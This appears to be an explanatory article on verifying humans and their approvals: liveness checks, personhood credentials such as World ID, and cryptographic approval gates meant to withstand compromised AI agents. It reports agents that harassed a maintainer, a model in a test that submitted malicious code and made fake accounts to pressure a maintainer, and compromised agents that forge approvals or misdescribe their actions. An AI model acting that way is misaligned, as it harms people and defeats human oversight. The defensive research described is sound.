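González and colleagues acknowledge that typing and other behavior still identify people less accurately than faces, fingerprints or irises do. A face matcher also compares a distance with a threshold. At sign-up, it typically compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, and later it can compare a new selfie with the first. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best programs reject fewer than 1% of genuine pairs of good-quality photographs while accepting fewer than one impostor in 100,000. Identical twins remain a problem, and poor webcams and old ID photographs raise the error rate.

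A face matcher compares images, so a photograph of the right person can pass. A liveness check tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. Some checks require the user to turn their head or follow a moving dot. Others analyze a short clip for signs of depth, skin texture or reflected light, without requiring any action.

The main international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, sets out how to test these checks against presentation attacks, in which someone holds a photograph, a screen or a mask up to the camera. Testers report the share of genuine people the check rejects and, for each type of attack, the share of attempts it accepts, since an average across types could hide one kind of mask that always works. The standard doesn't set a pass mark, so "tested to ISO 30107-3" means little without the results. As with Prolific's bot check, a test that finds no errors doesn't show that the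 error rate is zero. If 150 attempts with one type of mask all fail, the true success rate could still be about 2%.

In an injection attack, the attacker feeds generated video into the software in place of the camera's signal. Tests with masks and screens don't cover this kind of attack. Since 2024, the European technical specification CEN/TS 18099 has provided a way to test defenses against it. NIST's 2025 guidelines on digital identity also call for measures against injected and forged media in remote identity checks.

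By 2025, software on an ordinary gaming computer could replace a person's face during a live video call, with the new face following the user's expressions and head movements. Asking someone to turn their head is therefore a much weaker test than it used to be, and better video generators in 2026 have made visible flaws a less reliable sign of a fake. The stronger defenses try to verify that the video came from a real camera, which is easier in a phone app than in a desktop browser. It is hard to say how often attacks succeed against commercial checks, because much of the public data comes from companies that sell the checks, and they can count only the attacks they detect.

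Account renting makes the attacker's job even easier, because a stand-in can ask the account's owner for as many pictures as the software needs instead of having to find them. Often the owner is willing to sit in front of the camera, so the stand-in doesn't need generated video.

### Checks after sign-up

A face check at sign-up requires the owner's help for a few minutes. Checks at random moments during the work require the owner to stay available for as long as the stand-in is working. This would stop most outright sales, where the seller has taken the money and gone, and make renting less attractive to owners who expected to be paid for nothing. It would do little about a stand-in who lives with the owner and can call them to the screen. (Personhood credentials can also pass to another holder.)

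Typing and pointer records can cover the hours between face checks, and a company could sensibly use them only to decide whom to check. With the lenient threshold in the earlier example, the company would ask for 50 new selfies instead of 1,000, and the five owners flagged by mistake would each spend a minute taking a selfie rather than lose their jobs. The company should collect the typing template during a session in which it has also checked the owner's face, because otherwise it may enroll the stand-in.

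Repeating the checks also produces more false alarms. If each typing sample has a 0.51% chance of wrongly flagging an owner, and the errors are independent, about 10% of owners will be flagged at least once in 20 samples. In practice the errors will cluster, because an owner with a sprained wrist will keep failing and a stand-in who types like the owner will keep passing. The company must also store workers' face data or typing templates. Workers can't change these after a leak as they would a password, and laws on biometric data may restrict storing them.

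At an approval gate, a face check just before the click could catch a colleague using the engineer's unlocked laptop. Repeating it for hundreds of small requests would be tiresome, so an employer might reserve it for actions such as deleting backups, where a liveness check can also form part of a signature on the action. An engineer who had never opened the list of files would still pass the check.

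These checks would also have missed the contractor who admitted using AI on the job, because the right person was at the keyboard. A rater who retypes a chatbot's critique still types in their own rhythm and shows their own face to the camera. Stricter identity checks may even encourage raters to use chatbots. An account owner who has to stay near the computer for random selfies has less reason to give a stand-in 40% or 50% of the pay when a chatbot will write the critiques for almost nothing.

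## Personhood credentials

Face and typing checks require a company to know who its workers are and to keep records of their bodies or habits. Sometimes the company only needs to know that each account belongs to a different real person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows only this. The issuer certifies that it believes the holder is a real person to whom it has not already issued a credential.

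A personhood credential system has to meet two requirements. The first is a credential limit, which means the issuer gives each person at most one credential and uses expiry dates or repeated checks to make it harder for anyone else to use it. The second is unlinkable pseudonymity, which means the holder has a different pseudonym at each service. Even if the issuer and all the services pooled their records, they could not use the credential to link a person's activity across services. National digital IDs such as Estonia's don't offer this, because they let the other party see which citizen is acting.

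Adler and colleagues base their case for personhood credentials on the fact that AI systems in 2024 could not pass as people offline or break state-of-the-art cryptography. An offline enrollment step stops programs from getting a credential, and the cryptography stops them from forging one. The cryptographic protection lasts only as long as nobody finds an attack on the scheme in use, so an issuer has to be ready to replace that scheme.

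Two of the three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded World, an issuer that identifies people by their irises. The paper says it endorses no particular system.

### How a service refuses a second account

Adler and colleagues sketch one way to build such a system. For a rater who wants to join a labeling company, it would work like this:

1. The rater shows the issuer evidence of being a real person, such as a passport. The issuer checks that nobody has already enrolled with it.
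2. The rater's phone generates a private key, which never leaves the phone, and a matching public key. The issuer lets the rater add the public key to a list of valid ones. It can note that this passport has produced a credential without noting which key it was.
3. When the rater signs up with the labeling company, the phone proves that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list, without revealing which.
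4. The phone also sends a tag calculated from the private key and the company's name. The company stores the tag and refuses any later sign-up that produces the same one.

Step 3 relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. A classic protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr shows how this is possible for a single key. The private key is a number *x* and the public key is *y* = *g*^*x*, where everyone knows *g*. The calculations keep only remainders after division by very large numbers, which makes it easy to get *y* from *x* but infeasible to get *x* from *y*. The phone picks a random number *r* and sends *t* = *g*^*r*. The company replies with a random number *c*. The phone answers with *s* = *r* + *cx*, and the company checks that

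*g*^*s* = *t* × *y*^*c*

Someone who doesn't know *x* has almost no chance of answering an unpredictable *c* correctly. The random *r* keeps the answer from revealing *x*.

This protocol alone would reveal which public key belongs to the rater, so two companies could compare keys. A personhood credential therefore needs a longer proof showing that the phone could pass such a test for at least one key on the list. The proof must also show that the tag came from the same private key. Otherwise the rater could invent a new tag for every sign-up.

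Cryptographers call the tag a nullifier. The idea resembles one from digital cash, where a unique identifier stops people from spending the same coin twice. World's code documentation defines its own version by three inputs:

tag = one-way function of (user, service, action)

The same inputs always give the same tag, and changing any of them gives an unrelated one. Here is an invented example.

| Attempt | Tag | Result |
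|---|---|---|
| A rater opens an account at company A | 7f3a | Accepted |
| The same rater tries to open another there | 7f3a | Refused |
| The same rater opens an account at company B | c918 | Accepted, and B can't match it to A's record |
| The rater's cousin opens an account at company A | 20de | Accepted |

The company's choice of action determines whether a rater it has removed can return. If the action is "join this project", the rater can come back for the next project, but if it is "open an account", the removal is permanent.

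A repeated tag is an exact match, so it avoids the false links that come from comparing typing rhythms across accounts. But tags only reveal when someone uses the same credential more than once. If one person runs 30 accounts with 30 other people's credentials, every tag is different, and typing records might be the better evidence.

The privacy guarantee is also limited. Adler and colleagues point out that services can still track people through their browsers and other data. A labeling company that pays raters by bank transfer will learn their names anyway, so much of the benefit to them would be that the company doesn't need a copy of their passport or a scan of their face.

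### Documents, irises and vouching

The cryptography limits each credential to one account, but the issuer still has to make sure that each person gets only one credential. The table compares three ways to do this, drawing on Adler and colleagues and on DiResta's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*. DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher, also coauthored Adler's work.

| Basis | Sign of a second enrollment | Main advantage | Main weaknesses |
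|---|---|---|---|
| Government document | The same document number | States have already done the checking, and some passports carry signed data on a chip | About 850 million people have no official ID, and AI can produce convincing images of documents |
| Iris scan | A match with an earlier scan | Nearly everyone has irises, and they are hard to forge | The issuer needs trustworthy scanners, and people can't replace their irises after a leak |
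| Vouching | A suspicious pattern of connections | It needs no documents or body measurements | One person can enroll through separate social circles, and newcomers may have nobody to vouch for them |

World uses the Orb, a sphere about the size of a football that photographs a person's face and irises. The system converts the iris images into a code and checks whether the person has enrolled before.

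This search is much harder than unlocking a phone, because the software has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If 18 million people were enrolled, a face matcher that wrongly matched one pair in 100,000, which is good enough for many logins, would find about 180 false matches for every newcomer. Even with an error rate of one in a billion, the system would wrongly turn away about 1.8% of newcomers. This is a strong reason to use irises, which are more distinctive than faces.

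A labeling company's choice of method affects who can work for it. Accepting only passports excludes people who have none, and accepting only iris scans excludes people who live far from a scanner or object to the scan. Adler and colleagues favor having several issuers, so that people can choose and no single issuer controls access. But this loosens the limit on accounts per person, since one person may be able to open three accounts at a company that accepts credentials from three issuers.

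### Enrollment and deployments in 2026

Adler and colleagues cite 6 million sign-ups for World in July 2024. By March 2026, World was reporting nearly 18 million verified people in more than 160 countries, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026). That is about 0.2% of the world's population. Two other systems that Adler and colleagues mention were far smaller when last counted in 2022. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members, and Idena had several thousand.

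World has been trying to make its credential easier to use. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World upgraded the underlying protocol in April 2026 and said it was making the protocol open source so that any app could adopt it. In October, World made a separate World ID app available in more than 150 countries. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) describes three kinds of proof in the app. Proof of Human shows that someone is a unique person and requires a visit to an Orb. Proof of Presence needs only a quick check by phone, and Proof of Attributes confirms details such as age or nationality from government credentials. A labeling company that wants one account per person would have to ask for Proof of Human.

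Also in October, World announced a package for banks and other financial firms. It combines the app, a tool for video calls on Zoom and a tool for AI agents called AgentKit, according to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026). The investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck are among the early users of the Zoom tool. Nusca's *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (2026) reports that financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enroll employees.

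This is a smaller step than it may sound. Torpey (2026) notes in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call* that World named no bank as a customer. Some early users also have a financial interest in World's success because they or their cryptocurrency arms had bought its digital token.

The Zoom tool compares the face image from the Orb with a new selfie and with frames from the call. If all three match, a badge appears beside the participant's picture. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, but an employer can extend that to 30 days. In the fourth week, the badge shows that someone passed the check on that Zoom account within the past month, which is weak evidence about who is on the call now. The tool is also closer to an identity check than to an anonymous credential.

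*Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) reported at AgentKit's launch in March that it lets people with a World ID delegate their proof of personhood to AI agents. World demonstrated it by giving out 500 hats, limited to one per verified person. Agents found the online shop, applied a discount and completed the orders. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI agents* reports that people in four countries claimed all 500 and that creating extra agents didn't entitle anyone to extra hats.

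World argues that websites will need such limits because the number of agents can keep growing while the number of people is finite. The hats support this argument, but they were an easy test because few people would bother to borrow a stranger's credential to get one.

### The price of a false rater

Paid ratings give people a better reason to cheat. Suppose a labeling company lets anyone sign up and allows each account to complete one batch of ratings. An operator wants to submit 300 batches produced by agents. The total cost to the operator is

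cost = accounts × (price of an account + cost of running the agent − pay)

In this invented example, where a negative cost means a profit, an ordinary account costs $1, using someone's personhood credential costs $20, and running the agent costs $3 per batch.

| Pay per batch | Result with ordinary accounts | Result when each account needs a credential |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $300 profit | $5,400 loss |
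| $30 | $7,800 profit | $2,100 profit |

The limit makes the scheme unprofitable at the lower rate but not at the higher one. At $30 a batch, the operator can pay up to $27 for each credential without losing money, so the limit would protect well-paid specialist projects least. A saboteur who wanted to bias the chatbot might also consider a $5,400 loss worthwhile.

The operator would have to find 300 people willing to lend their credentials, which may be harder than raising the money. Adler and colleagues expect the limit to keep credential prices high, because few credentials are for sale and people have more to lose by selling their only one. But accepting several issuers weakens this effect. If each person lends credentials from three issuers for a total of $20, the operator needs only 100 people, and the loss at the lower rate falls from $5,400 to $1,400.

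A credential also makes other detection methods more valuable. If the company catches and bans a fifth of the 300 accounts each week, the operator has to replace 60, which costs $60 with ordinary accounts and $1,200 with credentials. But false alarms also do more harm to honest raters, who can't start again with a new account. Adler and colleagues recognize this risk for people who break a rule by accident, and recommend that services make their rules easy to find and understand.

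None of this affects genuine raters who delegate their own work. If 300 people enroll honestly and then all ask the same chatbot for its verdicts, nobody has to buy a credential, and the company sees 300 different tags.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a service may struggle to detect delegation that begins after sign-up. They suggest looking for signs such as an account that is active at all hours, which again requires behavioral records.

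### Sale, coercion and theft

DiResta expects some people to sell or rent access to their accounts, creating "mule" accounts like those already found in banking and telecommunications. Account renting is also common in labeling. Adler and colleagues accept that transfer is hard to prevent, and propose that credentials expire or that holders regularly prove they are still the person who enrolled. They note that repeated checks are hard to do while protecting privacy, so some issuers may find short expiry dates easier.

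Expiry, like repeated face checks, works better against the outright sale of a credential than against rental, because an owner who rents it out can keep renewing it. World's repeat check is a selfie that takes a few seconds.

Cryptographers have also proposed tying a credential to other secrets that the holder values, so that anyone who lends the credential also lends those secrets. A rater might rent out a credential that opens only a labeling account, but hesitate if it also opened their bank account. However, this would make theft more damaging, and it wouldn't help someone under coercion. A relative or employer who can force a person to hand over a credential can probably also force them to renew it.

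Theft creates a conflict between privacy and recovery. If the issuer keeps no record of which key belongs to whom, it doesn't know which key to cancel when a holder reports a stolen phone. If it just adds a new key, the old one may still work, leaving two credentials for one person. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, encrypted records or short expiry periods, and accept that an issuer might tolerate imperfect recovery to protect privacy.

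Replacing a key must not give the person a new tag, or a banned rater could return by reporting a lost phone. The latest version of World ID moves the credential from a single device to an account, so people can change keys and recover access, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. World calculates the tag from the user, so it should be possible to keep the same tag when the key changes. The account also works on several devices at once, which is convenient for the owner but might make the account easier to share.

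### Trusting the issuer

Cryptography does not correct an issuer's mistakes, because a proof based on a wrongly issued credential is as valid as any other. DiResta describes leaked audio from 2025 in which the founder of Humanity Protocol, another issuer, admitted that it had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million "Human IDs". If a labeling company had accepted those IDs, and each was equally likely to turn up, the chance that a given ID belonged to someone the issuer had verified would have been about one in nine.

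A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for its own use. Unlinkability makes this harder to detect, because a service can't trace a suspicious account to a particular enrollment. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, and an auditor could at least compare the number of valid keys with the number of enrollments.

Issuers gain other kinds of power as more services depend on them. They may be able to decide which services can use their credentials, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. DiResta warns of a "personhood oligopoly" in which a few large issuers control access to work and civic life. DiResta, like Adler and colleagues, wants several issuers so that a person rejected by one can go to another. This protects people from any single issuer, but it also lets a cheat obtain more credentials.

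Using World to verify data labelers would add a conflict of interest, because Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which buys ratings, and co-founded World, which could certify the raters. Even if World never abused that position, a rater in a dispute with OpenAI might reasonably want a credential from another issuer. World's token also gives it a commercial reason to enroll people quickly, and regulators in several countries have ordered it to stop collecting iris data or to delete what it had.

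### Agents in software projects

Two incidents from 2026 show what a personhood credential could change. DiResta describes how an agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, an open-source charting program. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the code. The agent then looked up Shambaugh's website and other work and published a post that called him weak and insecure. It was hard to find out who had deployed the agent.

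The UK AI Security Institute described the other incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a test that July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, and the institute says no harm resulted.

DiResta's essay distinguishes two problems that these incidents illustrate. In "Sybil collapse", one actor appears as many, and systems that count people stop working. In "attribution collapse", nobody can tell whether an agent is impersonating a person, carrying out a person's instructions or replacing the person's judgment with its own.

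The fake accounts are a Sybil problem. If the website hosting the project had required a credential for each account, the model would probably have had trouble creating them, since it has no irises or passport to enroll with. Even with access to one person's credential, it could have opened only one account per accepted issuer. But one account is enough to submit malicious code, so the maintainer would still have had to read the submitted code.

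The Rathbun case is an attribution problem, because one agent with one account did all the damage. A credential could have let the website suspend whoever was behind the agent and refuse their next agent, but it would not have told Shambaugh who that person was. Adler and colleagues note that suing the person behind an agent requires knowing who they are, which a personhood credential alone doesn't reveal.

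A requirement like this would also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Many people contribute to open-source projects under pseudonyms, and some have no credential that the website would accept. A project could instead allow contributions without a credential but review them more closely.

### Accountability and judgment

DiResta argues that the web will have to verify that an accountable person is "somewhere in the chain". Agents would act as that person's instruments, with limited, revocable authority. On this view, it doesn't matter that an agent wrote a comment or bought a hat, as long as a person is accountable for it.

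There is a good case for applying this to labeling. People already take responsibility for work they didn't do themselves, as when a manager signs accounts that a bookkeeper prepared. A rater who could lose access to future work has a reason to check an agent's output. Adler and colleagues add that if trustworthy people routinely put their credentials behind their agents, an agent without that backing will look suspicious. Where raters merely extend the designers' judgments to new cases, the developer may care only whether the labels are right.

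But accountability depends on somebody noticing the failure. A buyer soon notices when a seller doesn't deliver, but a rater who prefers the worse of two chatbot answers may never be caught, because there is usually no answer key. The penalty is also limited, because a company that knows a person only by an unlinkable credential can exclude them but can't recover its losses from them.

A stronger objection is that a developer who wanted a chatbot's verdict could run the chatbot directly, probably for less. If a rater is hired to supply independent evidence or to represent the public, a pasted verdict isn't the judgment the developer paid for, even if the rater accepts full responsibility for it.

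DiResta's argument is therefore most persuasive for the settings the essay mainly discusses, such as reviews, petitions and online transactions, where the main need is to limit each person's influence or to find someone responsible. Human oversight of AI is also meant to have a person catch the system's mistakes. If a second agent makes the decision under the person's credential, that person can be held responsible, but no human has checked the system's work.

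World Foundation makes a similar distinction in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a comment to US financial regulators. The comment separates four questions: whether a human is taking part, whether that human is unique within the system, whether it is the same human as before, and whether they approved a particular action. It treats control of a credential as separate from all four, and acknowledges that people can steal, transfer or share credentials. The foundation recommends extra checks of human presence for riskier actions.

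AgentKit makes the distinction more pressing because it makes lending a credential to an agent an ordinary feature. A labeling company could refuse delegated proofs and ask for a new selfie at the start of each session, but the rater could still take the selfie and then let an agent do the ratings.

An employer already knows who its engineers are, so proof at an approval gate that an engineer is a unique person adds little. It might help where a rule requires two different people to approve a deletion, since an agent that controlled one engineer's account couldn't invent a second approver. But if both engineers had lent their credentials to their agents, the two agents could satisfy the rule without either engineer's involvement.

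## Proving that a person approved a particular action

A personhood credential adds little at an approval gate, where an employer needs evidence that a particular engineer approved a particular deletion. A log entry that reads "approved" provides that evidence only if nobody else could have caused the entry.

A click or a typed "yes" proves little if the agent can operate the same browser or write in the same chat, because the system receives the same input whether the person or the agent answers. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on ten models and found that agents under an attacker's influence got past an approval gate at least once on at least seven of them.

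### What a passkey signs

A digital signature from a separate device is better evidence. Many people already use such signatures in the form of passkeys, which let them log in to a website with a fingerprint, face or PIN instead of a password. Passkeys follow a standard called WebAuthn, whose latest version is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026). (W3C is the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops standards for the web.)

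At registration, a device called an authenticator creates a private key and a matching public key for one website, which stores the public key. The authenticator may be a phone, a USB key or part of a laptop. When an engineer later uses the passkey to approve something, it works like this:

1. The company's server sends the browser a challenge, which is an unpredictable number that the server uses only once.
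2. The browser records the challenge and the website's address. It sends the authenticator a hash of this record, a short string that would change if the record changed.
3. The authenticator asks the engineer for a gesture, such as a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN.
4. The authenticator adds a record of its own, which includes the type of gesture, and signs the two together.
5. The server uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the challenge is the one it sent.

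In symbols, with ‖ meaning "followed by":

signature = sign(private key, authenticator's record ‖ hash of browser's record)

The authenticator's record contains two flags. The user presence flag means that someone interacted with the device, typically by touching it. The user verification flag means that the device also recognized a fingerprint or face, or accepted a PIN. The verification flag is evidence of the person's identity, but W3C points out that several people may have enrolled fingerprints on one device or know the same PIN.

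The flags are also only as trustworthy as the device that sets them. The standard allows an authenticator to be ordinary software on the user's computer, and its flags are weak evidence if an agent controls that computer. A company can ask for attestation, a signed statement about what kind of authenticator holds the key, and accept only kinds it trusts.

### The missing display

A company can link the signature to a particular action by calculating the challenge from a description of that action, so that the signature can't be used to approve anything else. But the challenge looks like a random number, and the authenticator doesn't show the user what it represents. If the authenticator has no screen, the browser displays the prompt. If an agent controls an engineer's computer, the engineer might read "delete temporary files" while the authenticator signs an approval to delete the backups.

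The first version of WebAuthn included an optional solution. Lindemann (2020) explained in a W3C discussion that the website could supply text, such as an order to transfer $1,000 between two accounts. The authenticator would display the text and sign its hash only if the user agreed. Browser makers didn't implement this. One participant in a later discussion, *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation*, understood that they had been unwilling to display text from websites in the browser's own interface.

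For payments, W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2022) offers a replacement. It lets an authenticator sign the merchant's web address, the amount and the currency, which a bank can then verify. Payment companies are also adapting passkeys to AI agents. PPC Land's *webauthn level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* lists an April 2026 payment, run by Mastercard and Rabobank, that an agent made and a person confirmed with a passkey. But Lindemann (2024), in *Revised txAuthSimple extension*, noted that browsers had no equivalent for anything other than payments, so actions like deleting backups aren't covered.

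### Approvals that an agent can't produce

Breckenridge and colleagues set out what an approval gate would need to withstand an agent that has taken over the user's computer. They call such a gate an inalienable human-in-the-loop protocol. It involves the person, the computer and the service that carries out the action, such as the server that stores the backups. The protocol must have two properties:

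- **Completeness:** if the person approves an action and everyone follows the protocol, the service accepts the approval.
- **Approval-binding:** nobody can make the service accept an approval for an action unless the person received a request for that action and approved it.

A service can be complete by accepting everything, or approval-binding by rejecting everything. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol can have both properties if every message between the person and the service passes through a computer that the agent controls.

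For the proof, suppose that a complete protocol exists and that the engineer and the server start with no shared secret. The agent runs a program that follows the engineer's procedure and always approves. The agent passes the server's messages to this program and sends back the answers. The server receives exactly what it would have received from a real approval, and because the protocol is complete, the server has to accept it. But the engineer never saw the request, so the protocol isn't approval-binding. A password wouldn't help, because the engineer would have to set it up and type it on the same computer.

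A secure protocol therefore needs a trusted entity outside the agent's control. This is usually a device such as a phone, though it could be a place such as a bank branch. Adding one is necessary but not sufficient, because the agent might still imitate the engineer to the device, or the device to the server. Two links need protection:

- **Person and device:** the device can show the person something that the agent can't read, or the person can send the device something that the agent can't forge.
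- **Device and service:** the service can send the device something that the agent can't read, or the device can send the service something that the agent can't forge.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a secure protocol exists if and only if both links meet these conditions. For the first link, a private screen is enough. The device can display the action there with a one-time code, and sign only after the engineer types that code into the computer. The agent can't learn the code until the engineer has decided to approve. For the second link, the manufacturer can certify that the signing key came from a genuine device, which prevents the agent from registering its own key.

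The weak form of this guarantee holds only if the engineer doesn't want to delegate, while the strong form holds even if the engineer would let the agent approve everything. The strong form requires a key that the engineer can't copy or share, and a physical step that the engineer can't switch off. The engineer can still approve a harmful action but can't plausibly claim that the agent gave the approval. The engineer can also ask another model for advice and follow it blindly, so even the strong form doesn't prove that the decision was the engineer's own.

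The researchers applied these conditions to existing devices.

| Device | Guarantee | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by email or text message | None | Neither link is protected |
| App that generates six-digit codes | None | The app never displays the action |
| USB security key without a screen | None | The computer controls what the user sees |
| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | None | The service can't verify that the key belongs to a genuine app |
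| Handheld bank card reader with a keypad | Weak | An owner who wants to delegate can do so |
| Wultra Talisman, a security key with a screen and keypad | Strong | Both links are protected, and the owner can't export the key |
| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | Strong | As above |

The USB security key protects its private key well, but it can't prove that a person approved a particular action, because it has no screen to show them the action. World's tool for human approvals also falls short, because its app displays a description that the agent wrote, which may not match the action.

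### Countersign

Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype called Countersign to show that ordinary phones can meet the conditions. When an engineer enrolls an Android phone, its secure hardware generates a signing key that nobody can export. A certificate that traces back to Google confirms this, names the app that created the key and states that each use requires a fingerprint or face check.

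When the agent requests a deletion, the phone displays the request. If the engineer passes the fingerprint or face check, the secure hardware signs exactly the text that the app displayed. With each approval, the server also obtains a fresh statement from Google that the app is genuine and the operating system is unmodified. The server needs this statement because the secure hardware can detect that a finger touched the sensor but not what was on the screen.

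The researchers tested Countersign on an Android phone, an iPhone and a Ledger wallet and showed that the system works, but they did not show that people use it carefully. Apple offers no equivalent of Google's statement, so the iPhone version provides the strong guarantee only if the service assumes that nobody has tampered with the operating system. Android once had a feature in which secure hardware drew the prompt itself, so the user didn't have to trust the rest of the phone. Support for it ended because few apps used it and it was expensive to maintain.

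Countersign has no backup of the signing key, because a copy would let the owner share it, so someone who loses their phone has to enroll again. The company must change its server to refuse any deletion that lacks a valid signature. A signature doesn't protect files that the agent can delete by another route, so files on the engineer's own laptop would need an isolated program to guard them. Breckenridge and colleagues consider it an open problem to extend this protection to the computers that run the most advanced AI models, where an agent might be able to interfere with its own oversight.

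### Seven properties of a good approval

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, start from a similar requirement. An approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that follows. They take the second condition from European payment rules, which require the code that authorizes a remote payment to be specific to the amount and payee that the payer sees. They divide the requirement into seven properties, which the examples here apply to the engineer.

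| Property | Requirement | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | The agent can't produce, answer or reuse an approval | The agent answers its own request |
| Effect binding | The signature covers the exact action that runs | The engineer approves deleting one folder, and the agent deletes another |
| Single use | Each approval expires and works once | Last week's approval permits a second deletion |
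| Trusted rendering | Trusted software describes the action, and labels any text from the agent as untrusted | The agent describes the backups as temporary files |
| Non-repudiation | Anyone with the public key can verify the signature | After an accident, the log contains only an unsigned "yes" |
| Scope integrity | Standing permission stays within limits that the person approved | Permission to delete one folder comes to cover them all |
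| Flood resistance | The agent can't get its way by asking repeatedly | The engineer gives in at the fiftieth request |

Common tools lack several of these properties. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software packages that developers use to build or connect agents. Of the eight approval mechanisms whose binding they could measure, four allowed the action to change after approval. None of the seven packages they tested for flood resistance limited the number of requests within a run. None of the ten packages produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

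### One email, from request to signed record

Kodathala and colleagues built a system called Agent Step-Up (ASU) to provide all seven properties. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a weekly report to a manager. The agent has been compromised, and its request includes a blind copy to an outside address, but its explanation mentions only the manager.

The agent can't send email directly. It has to submit the request to a gateway, a program on a separate computer, which proceeds as follows:

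1. The gateway rewrites the request in a standard form that lists the tool, every recipient, the subject, the body and other details. The agent's explanation isn't part of this form.
2. The gateway calculates a digest, which is a hash of the standard form. Adding or removing a recipient would change it.
3. The gateway displays a card on the user's phone. The title names both recipients, and a warning says that there are two. The agent's explanation is in a separate box marked as untrusted.
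4. The user notices the second recipient and refuses, so the gateway sends nothing.
5. The agent submits a new request without the blind copy. The gateway calculates a new digest and displays a new card.
6. The user approves. The phone's passkey signs a challenge that the gateway has calculated from the digest:

challenge = hash(digest, approval number, random number, terms of any standing permission)

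7. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and sends the email it has stored. If the agent resubmits the request with different details, the gateway refuses it.
8. The gateway keeps the signature as a receipt.

An auditor who has the user's public key can later confirm that the user's passkey signed this digest under this approval number. But the auditor has to trust that the gateway's page showed the user the right card, because an ordinary passkey doesn't display what it signs. Countersign requires less trust here because the server checks which app displayed the request.

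### How much the card helps

No people took part in the tests of ASU. The approvers were either simulated or language models, which some companies already use to approve agents' actions. Kodathala and colleagues compared the trusted card with a request in the agent's own words. One set of tests used 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, and had the agent lie about what it was doing. In another, 15 language models judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones.

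| Approver | Measure | Agent's description | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, compares every detail with the task | Attacks that succeed | 54% | 3% |
| Simulated, believes the agent's explanation | Attacks that succeed | 54% | 54%, or 5% with the explanation removed |
| 15 language models | Harmful requests refused | 30% | 98% |
| 15 language models | Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

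The drop from 54% to 3% is a best case, because the simulated approver checks more carefully than any person would. The second row describes someone who reads the agent's friendly explanation and ignores the rest of the card. Real people probably fall somewhere between the two, and these tests can't show where. Removing the explanation would be an easy precaution.

The results are real measurements, but they measure language models rather than people. In the email example, all 15 approved the blind copy when they saw only the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw the card. The 16% rate of false refusals is probably an overestimate, because most of those refusals were over placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of a real message. Without them, the rate would be about 2%.

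Binding each approval to a specific action also worked as intended. In tests with a simulated approver who sometimes overlooked details, four attacks that altered or reused an approval succeeded every time when the approval didn't specify the action, but never against ASU.

A trusted prompt on the agent's own computer worked as well as a separate phone in nearly every test, and the few exceptions weren't caused by the choice of device. This is consistent with the proof by Breckenridge and colleagues, which concerns an agent that controls the whole computer, because the agent in these tests never controlled the display. An employer who is confident that the agent can't control the whole computer may not need the phone, except to produce a signature that others can verify.

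### What A-Tag and Agent Authenticator attest

Two designs from November 2026 also produce signatures, but with different meanings. *A-Tag* (Gharib, Burns and Zizi, 2026) describes a way to tag a file as having passed through a live person's hands. A phone uses its motion sensors to check for the tiny movements of a human hand and, if the check succeeds, signs a hash of the file. Anyone can later check that the file hasn't changed and that the key belongs to a registered device.

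The motion check reportedly accepted a false signal about nine times in 61,000 attempts on Android, a rate of 0.00015. Gharib and colleagues work for Aerendir Mobile, the company behind A-Tag. The secure hardware protects the signing key, but the A-Tag app determines whether the motion check has succeeded, so the guarantee holds only if an agent can't alter or bypass the app. In Countersign's Android version, the secure hardware itself enforces the fingerprint or face check.

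*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) gives the agent its own signing key, so it does not need to use a person's. A separate program holds the key in secure hardware and signs each action the agent takes on an outside service. Beforehand, a person uses a passkey to sign a mandate that sets out what the agent may do, where and until when, and lists the actions that need fresh approval.

Each of the agent's signatures can carry two flags. "mb" means that the action is within the mandate, and "ha" means that a human approved this particular action, in which case the person's passkey signature is attached. For example, an engineer might sign a mandate that lets an agent edit one project for a week but requires approval for deletions. Each edit would then carry only "mb", and an approved deletion would carry both flags. World's AgentKit links an agent to a verified person, but this record would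 also show which actions that person had approved.

Ganesan has not yet built a full version. The design relies on ordinary passkeys for approval, so it also needs trustworthy software to display each request.

| Signature | What it attests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A-Tag | A registered device signed this exact file after detecting a live person | Who the person was, whether they read or wrote the file, and when they signed it |
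| Agent Authenticator with "mb" only | This agent's key signed the action, which fell within limits that a named person had set | Whether anyone knew about this action |
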